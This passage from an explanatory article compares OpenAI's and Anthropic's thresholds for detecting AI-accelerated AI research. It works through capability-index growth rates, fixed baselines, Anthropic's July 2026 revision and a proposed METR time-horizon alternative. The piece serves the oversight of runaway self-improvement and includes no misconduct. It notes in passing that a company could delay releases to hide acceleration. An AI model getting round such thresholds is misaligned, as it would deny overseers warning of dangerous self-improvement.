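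OpenAI's threshold triggers later than Anthropic's, and how much later depends on what "several" means. If AI progresses k times as fast as before for m months, it ends up (k − 1) × m months ahead of the old trend.

| Speed-up | Duration (months) | Progress made (months' worth) | Lead over the old trend (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 times | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 times | 6 | 30 | 24 |

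Anterola and colleagues show that with three months, the two thresholds allow the same lead. With six months, OpenAI's allows twice as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic can also act earlier than the table suggests, because its threshold applies if the company expects progress to double, even before it has observed a doubling.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that all the leading companies should be able to accept, with progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index and compare each company's newest leading model with an earlier one. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate is

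r = (C<sub>new</sub> − C<sub>old</sub>) / (t<sub>new</sub> − t<sub>old</sub>)

The company crosses the threshold if its index score rises at least five times as fast as the baseline rate between two releases at least three months apart. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rise of about 44 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well below the threshold of five times.

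It was faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but 134 days is a short period, and the comparison does not show that AI caused the speed-up. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, which was about as capable as its Mythos 5 model at AI research, had not crossed either part of the threshold.

The baseline rate of progress has to stay fixed for the same reason the weapons baseline does. If progress became 50% faster every year, comparing each year with the previous one would never show a doubling, yet after four years progress would be about five times as fast. The Anthropic scores show this effect on a small scale. Progress between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was 3.3 times as fast as the older trend, but only about 1.5 times as fast as progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

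A fivefold minimum is an optimistic threshold because it triggers late. Anterola and colleagues call it conservative, but they mean that it is unlikely to trigger without good cause. The model that breaks the trend has not yet contributed to the research behind its own score, so progress may be about to speed up further when the threshold triggers. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. But outsiders can calculate the rate from public scores. According to the critical essay, AI self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation had evaluated.

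Anthropic raised its own speed threshold in July 2026, at least on paper. The April version compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The July version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help. If a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it at its former level, AI would have doubled the rate. That would meet that part of the April test but not the July one.

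Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is more likely to stay steady than to accelerate. That fairly describes the danger it has in mind. But if the shortage of computing power ended while the AI tools remained, progress could double quickly, and the July test would not warn of it. The part of the threshold about replacing researchers might catch this case, but only if the tools could do all of the researchers' work. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

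The critical essay proposes replacing the speed test with a fixed level of ability. OpenAI would halt when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would measure this using METR's time horizon. This threshold would not depend on anyone's estimate of normal progress, and a company could not stay below it just by improving steadily. But Anterola and colleagues found that by May 2026 METR's test had only a few tasks left that the best models could not complete. Without longer tasks, METR could not tell when a model had reached the two-month threshold.
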